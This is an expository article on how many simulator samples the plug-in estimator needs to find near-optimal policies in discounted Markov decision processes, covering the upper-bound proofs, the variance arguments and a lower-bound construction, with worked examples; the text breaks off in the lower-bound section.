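# Sample complexity of the plug-in estimator in reinforcement learning with a simulator, from single-agent problems to games

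## Learning a near-optimal policy from a simulator

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence, where each action brings an immediate reward and also changes the situation in which the next action is chosen. The learner usually does not know how actions change the situation and has to find out from data. The most obvious way is to estimate the unknown probabilities by counting, then solve the problem as if the estimates were the true probabilities. This is the plug-in method, also called certainty equivalence or empirical planning. How much data does it need, and could a cleverer method need less? Researchers gave a first answer in 1998, but for the basic problem with a single decision-maker, they have had an answer correct up to constant factors only since November 2026. With several decision-makers whose interests conflict, the method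 still works but needs much more data, and parts of the question remain open.

### Markov decision processes

The basic problem is a finite discounted Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. A learner who takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and moves to a random next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward received t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Since no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, H_γ, because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter. When γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10. A reward ten steps away is then multiplied by about 0.35, and one fifty steps away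 by about 0.005.

A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward of a learner who starts in s and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the same total for a learner who takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

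The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The optimal values, V⋆ and Q⋆, satisfy the same equation, with V⋆(s) equal to the largest Q⋆(s, a) over all actions a. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that policies that use the whole history gain nothing over policies that look only at the current state. At least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. A policy π is ε-optimal if V^π(s) ≥ V⋆(s) − ε for every state s.

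In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. A working machine can be run hard, for a reward of 1 and a one-in-five chance of a breakdown, or gently, for a reward of 0.8 and no risk. A broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. From the working state, always running it gently has value 0.8 × 10 = 8. Always running it hard has value V = 1 + 0.9 (0.8 V + 0.2 × 0.9 V), or about 8.47, so it is optimal. Running the machine gently once and hard from then on loses only 0.047. Running it gently at every step loses ten times as much, 0.47, because the effective horizon is 10. The always-gentle policy is therefore 0.5-optimal but not 0.4-optimal. Estimation errors can accumulate over the horizon in the same way.

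When P is known, computing the best policy is called planning. Value iteration starts from any guess at Q⋆ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Policy iteration computes the exact Q-function of the current policy, switches every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) gives the same guarantee for both methods. The number of rounds needed to bring the error below a target is about H_γ times the logarithm of the ratio of the initial error to the target. This bound does not depend on the number of states, though each round takes longer when there are more of them.

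### The simulator, and what it leaves out

A learner who does not know P needs data, and any analysis must specify how the learner gets them. The simplest assumption is a generative model, or simulator, which takes any state and action the learner chooses and returns a next state drawn independently from P(· | s, a). Kearns and Singh introduced the idea in 1998 in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, where each call to the simulator returns one next state for every state-action pair. Earlier convergence proofs assumed that some exploration policy would try every action in every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh objected that such proofs mix up the quality of the data-gathering with the quality of the algorithm that uses the data, so they used the simulator to hold the data-gathering fixed while they measured the algorithm.

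A simulator removes the need for exploration. A robot in a real building cannot place itself in an arbitrary state, and some states may be hard to reach under any policy. Kearns and Singh noted that the transitions from one call to their oracle typically do not even form a path through the environment. They also sketched how a learner could replace the oracle with a fixed exploration policy. The number of steps needed to imitate one call then grows polynomially in the ratio of the time the policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour to the frequency of the state-action pair it visits least. This ratio is infinite if the policy never tries some pair.

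Simulators exist for driving, robotics and video games, among other things, so the assumption is not purely a convenience. It is also useful as a benchmark. A learner with a simulator can always use it to move through the environment one step at a time, so if it can't solve a task with a given number of samples, neither can a learner that has to move through the environment that way.

Under oblivious sampling, the learner fixes the number of queries for each pair in advance, for instance n for every pair. Under adaptive sampling, it may choose each query based on all earlier answers. In the machine example above, an adaptive learner could notice after a few queries that gentle running never breaks the machine, and use its remaining queries on hard running. Oblivious sampling is a special case of adaptive sampling, since an adaptive learner can ignore the earlier answers. A guarantee is therefore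 stronger if an oblivious method achieves it, and an impossibility result is stronger if it also rules out adaptive methods. Chen and colleagues observe that an almost uniform allocation is often good enough with one decision-maker, but that adaptive sampling can greatly reduce the number of queries needed in games.

### The plug-in method

With a simulator in hand the method takes four steps.

1. For each of the SA state-action pairs, draw n independent next states.
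2. Set the estimated probability P̂(s′ | s, a) to the number of times s′ came up, divided by n.
3. Form the empirical MDP, which has the original states, actions, rewards and discount factor but P̂ in place of P.
4. Run value iteration or policy iteration on the empirical MDP until the policy's value there is within 1/((1−γ)n) of the best possible value there, from every state. Return that policy.

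The learner draws SAn samples in total, and the planning in step 4 uses no new ones. The tolerance in that step comes from *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026), the sharpest analysis to date. With γ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the tolerance is 0.01, and value iteration started from zero reaches it in fewer than a hundred rounds. More precision would be wasted, because the sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n while the tolerance shrinks like 1/n.

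Zurek and Chen's guarantee holds for every policy that meets the tolerance, however the learner finds it. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020) had already emphasized this freedom in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, where they treated the planner as a black box. The learner can therefore use a faster planning algorithm in step 4 without changing the statistical analysis.

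Step 3 assumes the rewards are known, which is a small concession. If the rewards are unknown but fixed, the learner can find them exactly with one query per pair. If they are random, the learner has to estimate their averages, which Agarwal and colleagues say takes about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) samples per pair. Estimating the transitions takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per pair, which is larger by a factor of the effective horizon H_γ. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is about 100 samples per pair for the rewards and 1,000 for the transitions.

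### How many samples

Any finite sample can be misleading, so the guarantees hold "with probability at least 1−δ", where δ is the failure probability the learner will accept. Suppose the machine's operator does not know that the breakdown probability is 0.2 and estimates it by the plug-in method. Hard running is the better choice in the empirical MDP as long as the estimate is below 5/18, or about 0.278. An estimate of 0.1, though off by half, therefore leads to the same policy as the true probability, and the operator loses nothing. With n = 10, however, the operator sees three or more breakdowns about one time in three, and then wrongly chooses gentle running and loses 0.47. With n = 100, the chance of this mistake is about 3%, so a hundred samples per pair are enough for ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.04.

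For one small machine such a calculation is easy. The theory asks for a number of samples that suffices for every MDP with given S, A and γ, including the most awkward. The minimax rate is the number that the best possible method needs on the hardest problem of a given size. Authors state it in a notation that suppresses detail: O(·) hides constant factors, which do not depend on S, A, γ, ε or δ, and Õ(·) hides logarithmic factors such as log(SA/δ) as well. In that notation, the total number of samples for an ε-optimal policy is

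Õ( SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) ), which is the same as Õ( SA H_γ³ / ε² ).

The plug-in method achieves this, and on the hardest problems no method can beat it by more than the factors the notation hides. The strongest form of the result is from Zurek and Chen, who proved in November 2026 that O(SA log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)) samples suffice for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), beyond which every policy is ε-optimal. They also proved a matching lower bound for oblivious sampling. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues had proved a bound for the plug-in method with the same powers of S, A, H_γ and ε, but with a larger logarithmic factor and only for ε up to 1/√(1−γ).

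Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times as many, so the exponent on the horizon matters a good deal. The 1998 paper did not track that exponent. Agarwal and colleagues list the bound for phased Q-learning, the other algorithm that Kearns and Singh analysed, with H_γ raised to the seventh power instead of the third. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the seventh power gives ten million samples per pair, compared with one thousand for the third.

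### A model with most of its entries missing

In a problem with S = 1,000,000 states, A = 10 actions and γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10. With ε = 1, the learned policy's value must be within 1 of the optimum, a tenth of that range. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate gives 10³/1² = 1,000 samples for each of the ten million state-action pairs, or ten billion in all.

The transition model has one row for each state-action pair, and each row lists a million probabilities, for a total of ten trillion numbers. After 1,000 draws from a pair, its estimated row has at most 1,000 nonzero entries. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over all million states, the estimate assigns probability zero to at least 999,000 states that can occur and overestimates the probability of each of the others by a factor of at least 1,000. More careful counting cannot fix this, because each row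 has fewer samples than entries.

The figure of 1,000 is only a rough guide to how the number of samples scales. With the constant that Zurek and Chen prove, and δ = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 32 million samples per pair, which is more than the million entries in a row. They did not try to optimise their constants, so the true requirement may be much lower. Whatever the constant, for large enough problems these samples are too few to estimate the model accurately, because the samples per pair grow with the logarithm of S, while the length of a row grows with S itself. With a trillion states, for example, the same formula gives about 51 million samples per pair, while each row has a trillion entries.

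A good policy does not have to come from an accurate model. Before 1998, advocates of model-free methods such as Q-learning argued against building a model because learning an accurate one may take much more experience than learning a good policy. That premise is correct, but Kearns and Singh found that their own estimated model, which they described as "a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities", was still good enough for a near-optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the plug-in method works with fewer samples than the model has entries whenever ε² is well above 1/((1−γ)³S), which is 0.001 in the example.

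A model this poorly estimated can still give a good policy, partly because the Bellman equation uses each row of P only to compute the average value of the next state. A thousand draws can estimate that average well even when they give poor estimates of the individual entries. Two difficulties remain. Small errors in these averages accumulate over the horizon, and the learner evaluates its values and policy on the same samples it used to compute them.

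### Two players

An MDP can model other agents only as a fixed part of the environment. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed Markov games to remove that restriction. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players choose an action in each state, the state and the two actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP. A Nash equilibrium (NE) is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only their own, and in an ε-NE neither gains more than ε. Shapley proved in 1953 that discounted games of this kind always have an equilibrium, but its policies may have to be random. For example, rock-paper-scissors can be treated as a game with one state, a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a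 loss, and γ = 0.9. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper, for a total of −10, and always picking paper or scissors can be exploited in the same way. A player who picks each of the three with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every opponent, so when both do this, neither can gain by deviating. If both players instead choose rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, either could switch to always playing paper, but would win only 0.1 per round on average, or 1 over the effective horizon of 10, so this pair of policies is a 1-NE.

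## How errors in the estimated model become errors in value

With a single agent, the plug-in method compares policies by their values in the empirical MDP, where almost every transition probability may be wrong. An exact formula gives the effect of these errors on the value of any one policy. Crude bounds on the formula's terms lead to a requirement of about S²A H_γ⁴/ε² samples, and careful bounds reduce this to about SA H_γ³/ε².

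### The simulation identity

Fix a policy π. Let P_π be the S × S matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that a learner who follows π moves from s to s′, and let r_π be the list of expected rewards, one per state. The Bellman equation for all states at once is V^π = r_π + γP_πV^π, where P_πV^π lists the average value of the next state from each current state. In the empirical MDP the same policy has values V̂^π, which satisfy V̂^π = r_π + γP̂_πV̂^π. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards:

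V̂^π − V^π = γP̂_πV̂^π − γP_πV^π = γP̂_π(V̂^π − V^π) + γ(P̂_π − P_π)V^π.

The last step adds and subtracts γP̂_πV^π. Collecting the terms in V̂^π − V^π on the left and multiplying by an inverse matrix gives the simulation identity:

V̂^π − V^π = γ(I − γP̂_π)⁻¹(P̂_π − P_π)V^π.

The factor (P̂_π − P_π)V^π lists the one-step error at each state, which is the difference between the estimated and the true average of the next state's value. The inverse matrix equals I + γP̂_π + γ²P̂_π² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by a learner who starts from s in the empirical MDP, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. The error in the value of a state is therefore γ times the expected discounted sum of the one-step errors at the states the learner visits. Each row of the inverse sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = H_γ, so the error in value is at most γH_γ times the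 largest one-step error.

Suppose the operator estimates that the machine breaks down with probability 0.3 when run hard, when the true probability is 0.2. Under the policy of always running hard, the working state is worth 8.47 and the broken state 7.63. The one-step error is 0.1 × (7.63 − 8.47), or about −0.085, in the working state and zero in the broken state. In the empirical MDP, a trajectory that starts in the working state makes 7.87 discounted visits to that state on average. The identity therefore gives a value error of 0.9 × 7.87 × (−0.085), or −0.60. Solving the empirical MDP directly gives the same error, since the working state is worth 7.87 there instead of 8.47.

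Swapping the two MDPs in the derivation gives a second version of the identity, which counts visits in the true MDP and applies the one-step errors to V̂^π. The original version is easier to use for a policy chosen before sampling, because V^π then does not depend on the samples.

### Three sources of loss

The learner cares about the true value of the policy π̂ that the planner returns. Its loss compared with an optimal policy π⋆ splits into three differences:

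V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The learned policy π̂ can be worse than the optimal policy π⋆ because the learner underestimates the value of π⋆, overestimates the value of π̂, or plans imprecisely in the empirical MDP. The planning error is at most the planner's tolerance, because π⋆ cannot have a higher value in the empirical MDP than the best policy there. So if the learner estimates the values of both π⋆ and π̂ to within ε/2, the value of π̂ is within ε plus the planner's tolerance of optimal.

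The operator who estimates a breakdown probability of 0.3 undervalues hard running by 0.60. Gentle running looks better by 0.13, so the planning term is −0.13. Gentle running never breaks the machine, so the operator overvalues it by 0. The three terms sum to 0.47, which is the true loss from running the machine gently instead of hard.

Agarwal and colleagues organised their 2020 proof around this split, and Zurek and Chen replaced it with a shorter argument in 2026. The evaluation error of the optimal policy π⋆ is the easier one to bound, because π⋆ does not depend on the samples and standard inequalities for independent draws apply to it. The error of the learned policy π̂ is harder to bound because the planner chooses π̂ using the samples, and it tends to pick policies whose values they happen to overestimate.

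### Estimating whole rows, or only averages

The crudest way to bound the one-step errors is to estimate every row of P accurately. The one-step error in a state is at most H_γ, the largest possible value, times the sum of the absolute errors in that state's row (twice the total variation distance). Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, use an inequality that bounds this sum by √(2S log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1−δ. Multiplying by H_γ for the size of the values and by another H_γ for the length of the trajectory gives an error in value of order H_γ²√(S/n), up to logarithms. The learner then needs about S H_γ⁴/ε² samples per pair, or S²A H_γ⁴/ε² in total. In the problem with a million states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is ten billion samples per pair, compared with a thousand from the minimax rate.

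This bound holds for every list of values between 0 and H_γ at once, including lists that depend on the samples, so it covers the learned policy. But for a fixed policy it wastes a factor of S, because evaluating the policy requires only one average per state.

That average is easy to control. The estimated average in state s is the mean of n independent draws of V^π(s′), each between 0 and H_γ. Hoeffding's inequality deals with exactly this situation: the mean of n independent draws from a range of width B misses its expected value by more than B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. Allowing each state a failure probability of δ/S covers all the states together, and puts S inside the logarithm instead of in front of it. With the simulation identity, the error in value is at most

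γH_γ²√(log(2S/δ)/(2n)).

The requirement falls to about H_γ⁴/ε² samples per pair, or ten thousand in the example. Until 2012, sample bounds for estimating the optimal action-values grew with the fourth power of the horizon.

The bound is still loose because it treats every state as if its next value could be anywhere between 0 and H_γ. A state has value H_γ only if every reward from then on is certain to be 1, and value 0 only if every reward is certain to be 0. A step that could lead to either extreme can have the maximum uncertainty, but no uncertainty remains after it. No trajectory can therefore have maximum uncertainty at every step, and Hoeffding's inequality cannot account for this because it is applied to each step separately.

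### Why the variances add up to so little

Bernstein's inequality replaces the width of the range with the standard deviation. If the draws have standard deviation σ and lie in a range of width B, their mean misses its expected value by at most

σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 2B log(2/δ)/(3n)

with probability at least 1−δ. The second term shrinks like 1/n, so the first dominates when n is large. Let σ(s) be the standard deviation of the next state's value V^π(s′) when the learner leaves s under π. By the simulation identity, the main part of the error in value is then √(2 log(2S/δ)/n) times the accumulated standard deviation, E[σ(s₀) + γσ(s₁) + γ²σ(s₂) + …], where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states along a trajectory.

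Bernstein's inequality alone does not improve the worst-case bound. Chen and colleagues show that bounding each σ(sₜ) by H_γ gives an accumulated standard deviation of H_γ², which leads back to H_γ⁴. The improvement comes from bounding the whole sum at once.

Let G be the total discounted reward from state s and let W(s) be its variance. For a deterministic policy the first reward is certain, so G = r + γG′, where G′ is the total discounted reward from the next state s′. The variance of G′ has two parts: the average variance that remains once s′ is known, and the variance of the expected reward from s′, which is σ²(s). Hence

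W(s) = γ²σ²(s) + γ² E[W(s′)].

This is a Bellman equation with γ²σ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor. Applying it again to W(s′), and so on, gives

W(s) = γ² E[σ²(s₀) + γ²σ²(s₁) + γ⁴σ²(s₂) + …].

The one-step variances along a trajectory, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward. That variance is at most γ²H_γ², because the discounted sum of the rewards after the first lies between 0 and γH_γ. The sum in the brackets is therefore at most H_γ² in expectation. If each variance could separately reach H_γ², the sum could be about H_γ³/2.

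Formulae for the variance of the discounted reward go back to *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (Sobel, 1982), which also briefly discusses the obstacles to using them in algorithms that maximise the mean reward minus a multiple of its standard deviation. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) used the variance recursion to work out how many samples are needed.

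The error bound involves standard deviations discounted by γᵗ, and the recursion involves variances discounted by γ²ᵗ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality takes care of the square root:

(E[σ(s₀) + γσ(s₁) + …])² ≤ H_γ × E[σ²(s₀) + γσ²(s₁) + γ²σ²(s₂) + …].

To compare sums discounted by γ²ᵗ and γᵗ, Agarwal and colleagues write I − γ²P_π as (1−γ)I + γ(I − γP_π). Multiplying by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives a matrix with nonnegative entries whose rows sum to 1 + γ. Replacing γ²ᵗ with γᵗ therefore at most doubles the sum's maximum over starting states. The right-hand side is then at most H_γ × 2H_γ², so the accumulated standard deviation is at most √(2H_γ³), which is the total-variance bound that the error analysis needs. The main part of the error in value is at most 2√(H_γ³ log(2S/δ)/n), so about H_γ³/ε² samples per pair are enough, or a thousand in the example.

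This argument still has a gap, because the simulation identity counts visits in the empirical MDP while the total-variance bound applies to trajectories in the true one. For very large n the two hardly differ. For smaller n, Chen and colleagues notice that the difference between the two accumulated standard deviations is itself an evaluation error, for the same policy with σ(s) as the reward. Applying the identity and Bernstein's inequality to this error leaves a smaller one of the same kind. Each round multiplies the remaining error by a factor of order √(H_γ/n), up to logarithms, and about log H_γ rounds suffice. The resulting theorem, which they credit to work by Li and co-authors from 2020 onwards, shows that on the order of H_γ³ log(S H_γ/δ)/ε² samples per state are enough to evaluate any fixed policy to within ε, for every ε up to H_γ.

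In 2012, Azar and colleagues proved that the plug-in estimate Q̂⋆ is within ε of the optimal action-values Q⋆ for every state-action pair, with a total of order SA H_γ³ log(SA/δ)/ε² samples, for ε below 1. They bounded the error from above and below by accumulated one-step errors on V⋆, which is fixed even though the optimal policy of the empirical MDP depends on the samples. The restriction on ε comes from a leftover term of order H_γ³/n, up to logarithms. When n is about H_γ³/ε², this term is about ε², which is smaller than ε only when ε is below 1. Zurek and Chen's 2026 theorem has the same logarithm without the restriction, so the guarantee for Q⋆ now covers every ε up to H_γ.

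### The three scales in one small problem

A process gives a reward of 1 at each step, then continues with probability q = 0.9 or stops permanently. With discount factor γ, its value satisfies V = 1 + γqV, so V = 1/(1−γq), which is 5.26 for γ = 0.9. The learner knows the reward but not q, so it draws n = 1,000 next states and estimates q by the fraction q̂ that continue.

The standard error of q̂ is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.0095. A small change in q changes V by γ/(1−γq)² = 24.9 times as much, so the standard error of V̂ is about 0.24. The simulation identity gives the same result. The value of the next state is either 5.26 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5.26 × 0.3 = 1.58. The process makes 5.26 discounted visits to the rewarding state, so the accumulated standard deviation is 5.26 × 1.58 = 8.3. Multiplying by γ and dividing by √1,000 gives 0.24.

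Without constants and logarithms, the total-variance bound on the error is H_γ^1.5/√n = 1.0, and the bound from Hoeffding's inequality is H_γ²/√n = 3.2. Both are well above 0.24 because this process is easier than the worst case. Its total reward has a variance of only 7.5, compared with the limit of γ²H_γ² = 81 in the proof.

If q stays at 0.9, lengthening the horizon from 10 to 100 raises the standard error by a factor of only 3.3, because the process usually stops long before the discounting matters. In other versions of the process, the standard error does grow roughly as the horizon to the power 1.5. Azar and colleagues study chains of this kind in which the chance of stopping is about a third of 1−γ. With n = 100,000, the standard error is then about 0.03 for γ = 0.9 and about 1.0 for γ = 0.99. It grows by a factor of about 34, while H_γ^1.5 grows by a factor of about 32. No analysis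 of the plug-in method could prove a smaller power of the horizon for such chains.

### Good estimates do not guarantee a good policy

A learner with an accurate estimate of Q⋆ would naturally act greedily, choosing in each state the action with the highest estimated value. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if the estimate is within ε of Q⋆ everywhere, this policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in value compared with the optimal policy. The greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the optimal action's, and each estimate is off by at most ε, so the greedy action's true value is at most 2ε lower. The learner may lose this much at every step, so the discounted total is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1−γ).

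The machine example shows that the bound is tight. In the working state, Q⋆ is 8.475 for hard running and 8.427 for gentle running. Errors of just over 0.024, in opposite directions, reverse this order. The greedy learner then runs the machine gently forever and loses 0.47, which is twenty times the error, or 2εH_γ.

Because of this loss, the 2012 theorem does not show that the plug-in method finds good policies with H_γ³/ε² samples per pair. To guarantee an ε-optimal policy through the greedy bound, the learner would have to estimate Q⋆ to within ε/(2H_γ). That takes 4H_γ² times as many samples, which raises the power of the horizon from three to five. In the example, the requirement would rise from 1,000 samples per pair to 400,000.

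The greedy bound is loose for the plug-in method, though. It allows arbitrary errors in the estimate of Q⋆, but the errors in Q̂⋆ all come from one estimated model, so they must be consistent with each other. The machine's operator prefers gentle running only if the estimated breakdown probability exceeds 5/18. At that point the estimated action-value of hard running is 8.0 instead of 8.47, so the loss is no larger than the error in Q̂⋆.

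In their 2013 paper, Azar and colleagues proved that the plug-in method avoids the extra factor when ε is small enough. They split the one-step errors on the true values of the learned policy into errors on V⋆ and errors on the difference V⋆ − V^π̂. They controlled the first part with Bernstein's inequality and the total-variance bound. Because the difference depends on the samples, they used the looser row-by-row bound for the second part, which gives a term equal to the loss times a factor of order H_γ√(S/n). When n is at least about S H_γ², this factor is at most one half, so they could move the term to the other side of the inequality and solve for the loss. The plug-in method therefore finds an ε-optimal policy with a total of order SA H_γ³ log(SA/δ)/ε² samples, the same as for estimating Q⋆.

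But a sample size of H_γ³/ε² per pair exceeds S H_γ² only if ε is below about √(H_γ/S). In the problem with a million states and γ = 0.9, that threshold is 0.003, while values range from 0 to 10. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires at least 100 million samples per pair, a hundred times the number of entries in a row of the transition matrix. With that many samples, the learner could estimate the model itself fairly well, so the theorem does not explain why a poor model can give a good policy. Agarwal and colleagues extended the guarantee to larger ε in 2020, and Zurek and Chen covered the full range up to H_γ in an earlier paper of 2025. Both results required a better way to handle the dependence between the learned policy and the samples.

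### Errors in a particular problem

The worst-case rate can greatly overstate the error in an easy problem, as it does for the process that stops with probability 0.1. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, asked what the plug-in error depends on in a given problem, when the policy is fixed and the learner only has to evaluate it. They allowed noisy rewards. For known rewards, their bound on the largest error over all states is, up to a constant,

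γ√(log(8S/δ)/n) × (accumulated standard deviation) + γH_γ × (span of V^π) × log(8S/δ)/n,

where the accumulated standard deviation is the largest over all starting states and the span is the gap between the largest and smallest values of V^π. Noise in the rewards adds a term of order H_γ/√n times its standard deviation. The theorem requires n to be at least of order H_γ² log(S/δ). With noisy rewards some such condition is unavoidable, but the two authors suspect that it could be weaker when the rewards are deterministic.

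The leading term keeps the same accumulated standard deviation as before instead of replacing it with its worst case. In a three-state example, Pananjady and Wainwright find that this standard deviation grows only in proportion to H_γ. At γ = 0.99, the error is therefore 10 times smaller than the H_γ^1.5 bound implies and 100 times smaller than the H_γ² bound implies, so reaching a given accuracy takes 100 and 10,000 times fewer samples, respectively. They also prove a version of the bound that uses estimates in place of the unknown P and V^π. A learner can compute this version from the data, apart from the unspecified constant, and use it to check whether an evaluation is accurate enough.

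They also proved local lower bounds, which limit how well any estimator can do on the hardest problem within a restricted class. For problems with bounded rewards, the plug-in method is optimal up to constants and has an error of order H_γ^1.5/√n, up to logarithms. For the narrower class of problems in which σ(s) is at most ϑ in every state, the lower bound is of order H_γϑ√(log S/n), for γ of at least ½ and under mild conditions on n and the span. The leading term of the plug-in error matches this bound, but the bound has no term corresponding to the span term.

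Pananjady and Wainwright construct problems in which the plug-in error grows with the span, so the span term is not just a weakness of the proof. This can happen when the process very rarely visits a state with an extremely high or low value. Such a state adds little to the variance, but if it turns up once among the n draws, it can pull the estimated average far from the true one.

A median is less sensitive to such accidents, so the two authors divide the draws from each state into 8 log(4S/δ) groups, average the next state's value within each group, and use the median of these averages in the Bellman equation. The error of this median-of-means estimator has no span term and matches, up to constants, the lower bound for the class with limited σ(s). For bounded rewards, however, its guarantee is worse than the plug-in guarantee by a factor of √H_γ, which they believe a better proof could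 remove.

They tested both estimators on a chain like the one above, but with an adjustable reward after the chain stops. Setting this reward closer to 1 reduced the loss from stopping. According to the theory, the error should grow like H_γ to the power 1.5, 1 or 0.5 in the three versions they simulated. With 10,000 samples per state and 1,000 repetitions, the fitted powers for both estimators agreed well with these predictions.

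When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most H_γ, so the span term is at most of order H_γ²/n, up to logarithms. This is smaller than the worst-case error of H_γ^1.5/√n once n exceeds H_γ by a logarithmic factor. The plug-in method's error can therefore noticeably exceed the local lower bound only in problems that are much easier than the worst case and contain rare states with extreme values.

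## The smallest number of samples any method can use

On the chains of Azar and colleagues, the plug-in method needs about H_γ³/ε² samples per pair, but another method might make better use of the same samples. Ruling this out requires a proof that the samples contain too little information for any method to do better. The usual proof starts with many problems that are almost identical but have different best policies. A learner that does well on all of them must in effect identify which one it faces, so the number of samples needed to do this is a lower bound for every method.

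### One planted action

The construction behind Zurek and Chen's lower bound has one state that never pays anything and S−1 paying states, in which every action earns a reward of 1. After each action in a paying state, the process either stays in that state or falls into the worthless state for good. The actions differ only in the probability of staying, where ε′ = (1−γ)²ε:

- γ + ε′/2 for the baseline action, which every paying state has;
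- γ for the ordinary actions;
- γ + ε′ for the planted action, which exists in only one state.

The planted action can be any of the A−1 non-baseline actions in any of the S−1 rewarding states, so there are m = (S−1)(A−1) different problems.

If an action keeps the process in its current state with probability q, repeating it has value 1/(1−γq), as in the earlier stopping process. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the staying probability is 0.900 for an ordinary action (value 5.26), 0.905 for the baseline (5.39) and 0.910 for the planted action (5.52). The best choice is therefore the planted action in the planted state and the baseline in every other state that gives a reward.

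A good policy reveals the planted pair. Zurek and Chen show that a policy loses at least ε/9 times the probability with which it picks a wrong action in a state. If it loses less than ε/27 everywhere, it must pick the best action in every paying state with probability above 2/3. Such a policy favours a non-baseline action in exactly one state, and that state and action are the planted pair. Without baseline actions, all actions in the unplanted states would be equally good, so a good policy could favour any of them and would not reveal the pair.

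### What one sample reveals

Suppose an outcome x has probability P(x) under one hypothesis and Q(x) under another. The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) measures how strongly the outcome favours the first hypothesis. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of this evidence when the first hypothesis is true:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it adds up over independent samples, so n samples have n times the divergence of one. A sample from a paying state has only two outcomes, staying or falling. For staying probabilities p and q, the divergence is

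kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)),

or roughly (p−q)²/(2q(1−q)) when p and q are close. Between 0.91 and 0.90 it is 0.00057, and in the opposite direction 0.00059.

Processing data never increases the divergence, so if a learner gives some answer with probability a in one problem and b in another, the divergence between its data in the two problems must be at least kl(a, b). Suppose a learner must tell whether a single action stays with probability 0.91 or 0.90, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. It needs a total divergence of at least kl(0.99, 0.01), or about 4.5, which takes about 7,900 samples.

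The factor H_γ³ comes from the value's sensitivity to q and the small variance of each transition. A small change in q again changes the value by γ/(1−γq)² times as much, which here is about H_γ²/4. Changing the value by order ε therefore takes a change in q of only order ε/H_γ². The divergence per sample is about the square of this change divided by the variance q(1−q), which is about 1/H_γ because the process rarely falls. This gives a divergence of order ε²/H_γ³, so the learner needs a multiple of H_γ³/ε² samples. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the divergence per sample is about 0.0000005, roughly a thousandth of what it is at γ = 0.9.

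Before 2012, the best lower bounds grew only as the square of the horizon. They used problems closer to a bandit, a one-state problem in which the learner has to find the best of several actions. If a single fair coin decides between a reward of 1 forever and nothing forever, shifting its bias by ε/H_γ changes the value by about ε, and each sample carries information of order ε²/H_γ² about the shift. Azar and colleagues raised the power from two to three by adding states that usually return to themselves, where a small change in one probability affects every later step.

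They also chose a good value for the chance of falling. If this chance is x, a sample carries information roughly proportional to (1−γ+γx)⁴/x, which is smallest at the value they used, x = (1−γ)/(3γ). At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.037, and each sample carries about 40% less information than when the chance of falling is 0.1. Zurek and Chen's simpler choice of 1−γ weakens their lower bound by only a constant factor.

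### Counting the samples

Suppose a learner's policy reveals the planted pair with probability at least 1−δ in each of the m problems. When pair j is planted, all the wrong answers together have probability at most δ, so an average wrong answer k has probability at most δ/(m−1). When pair k is planted, answer k must have probability at least 1−δ. The data in these two problems must therefore differ by a divergence of about log(m/δ). A divergence of about log(1/δ) was enough when there were only two problems to tell apart. The extra log m arises because the learner must avoid choosing any of the m−1 other candidates.

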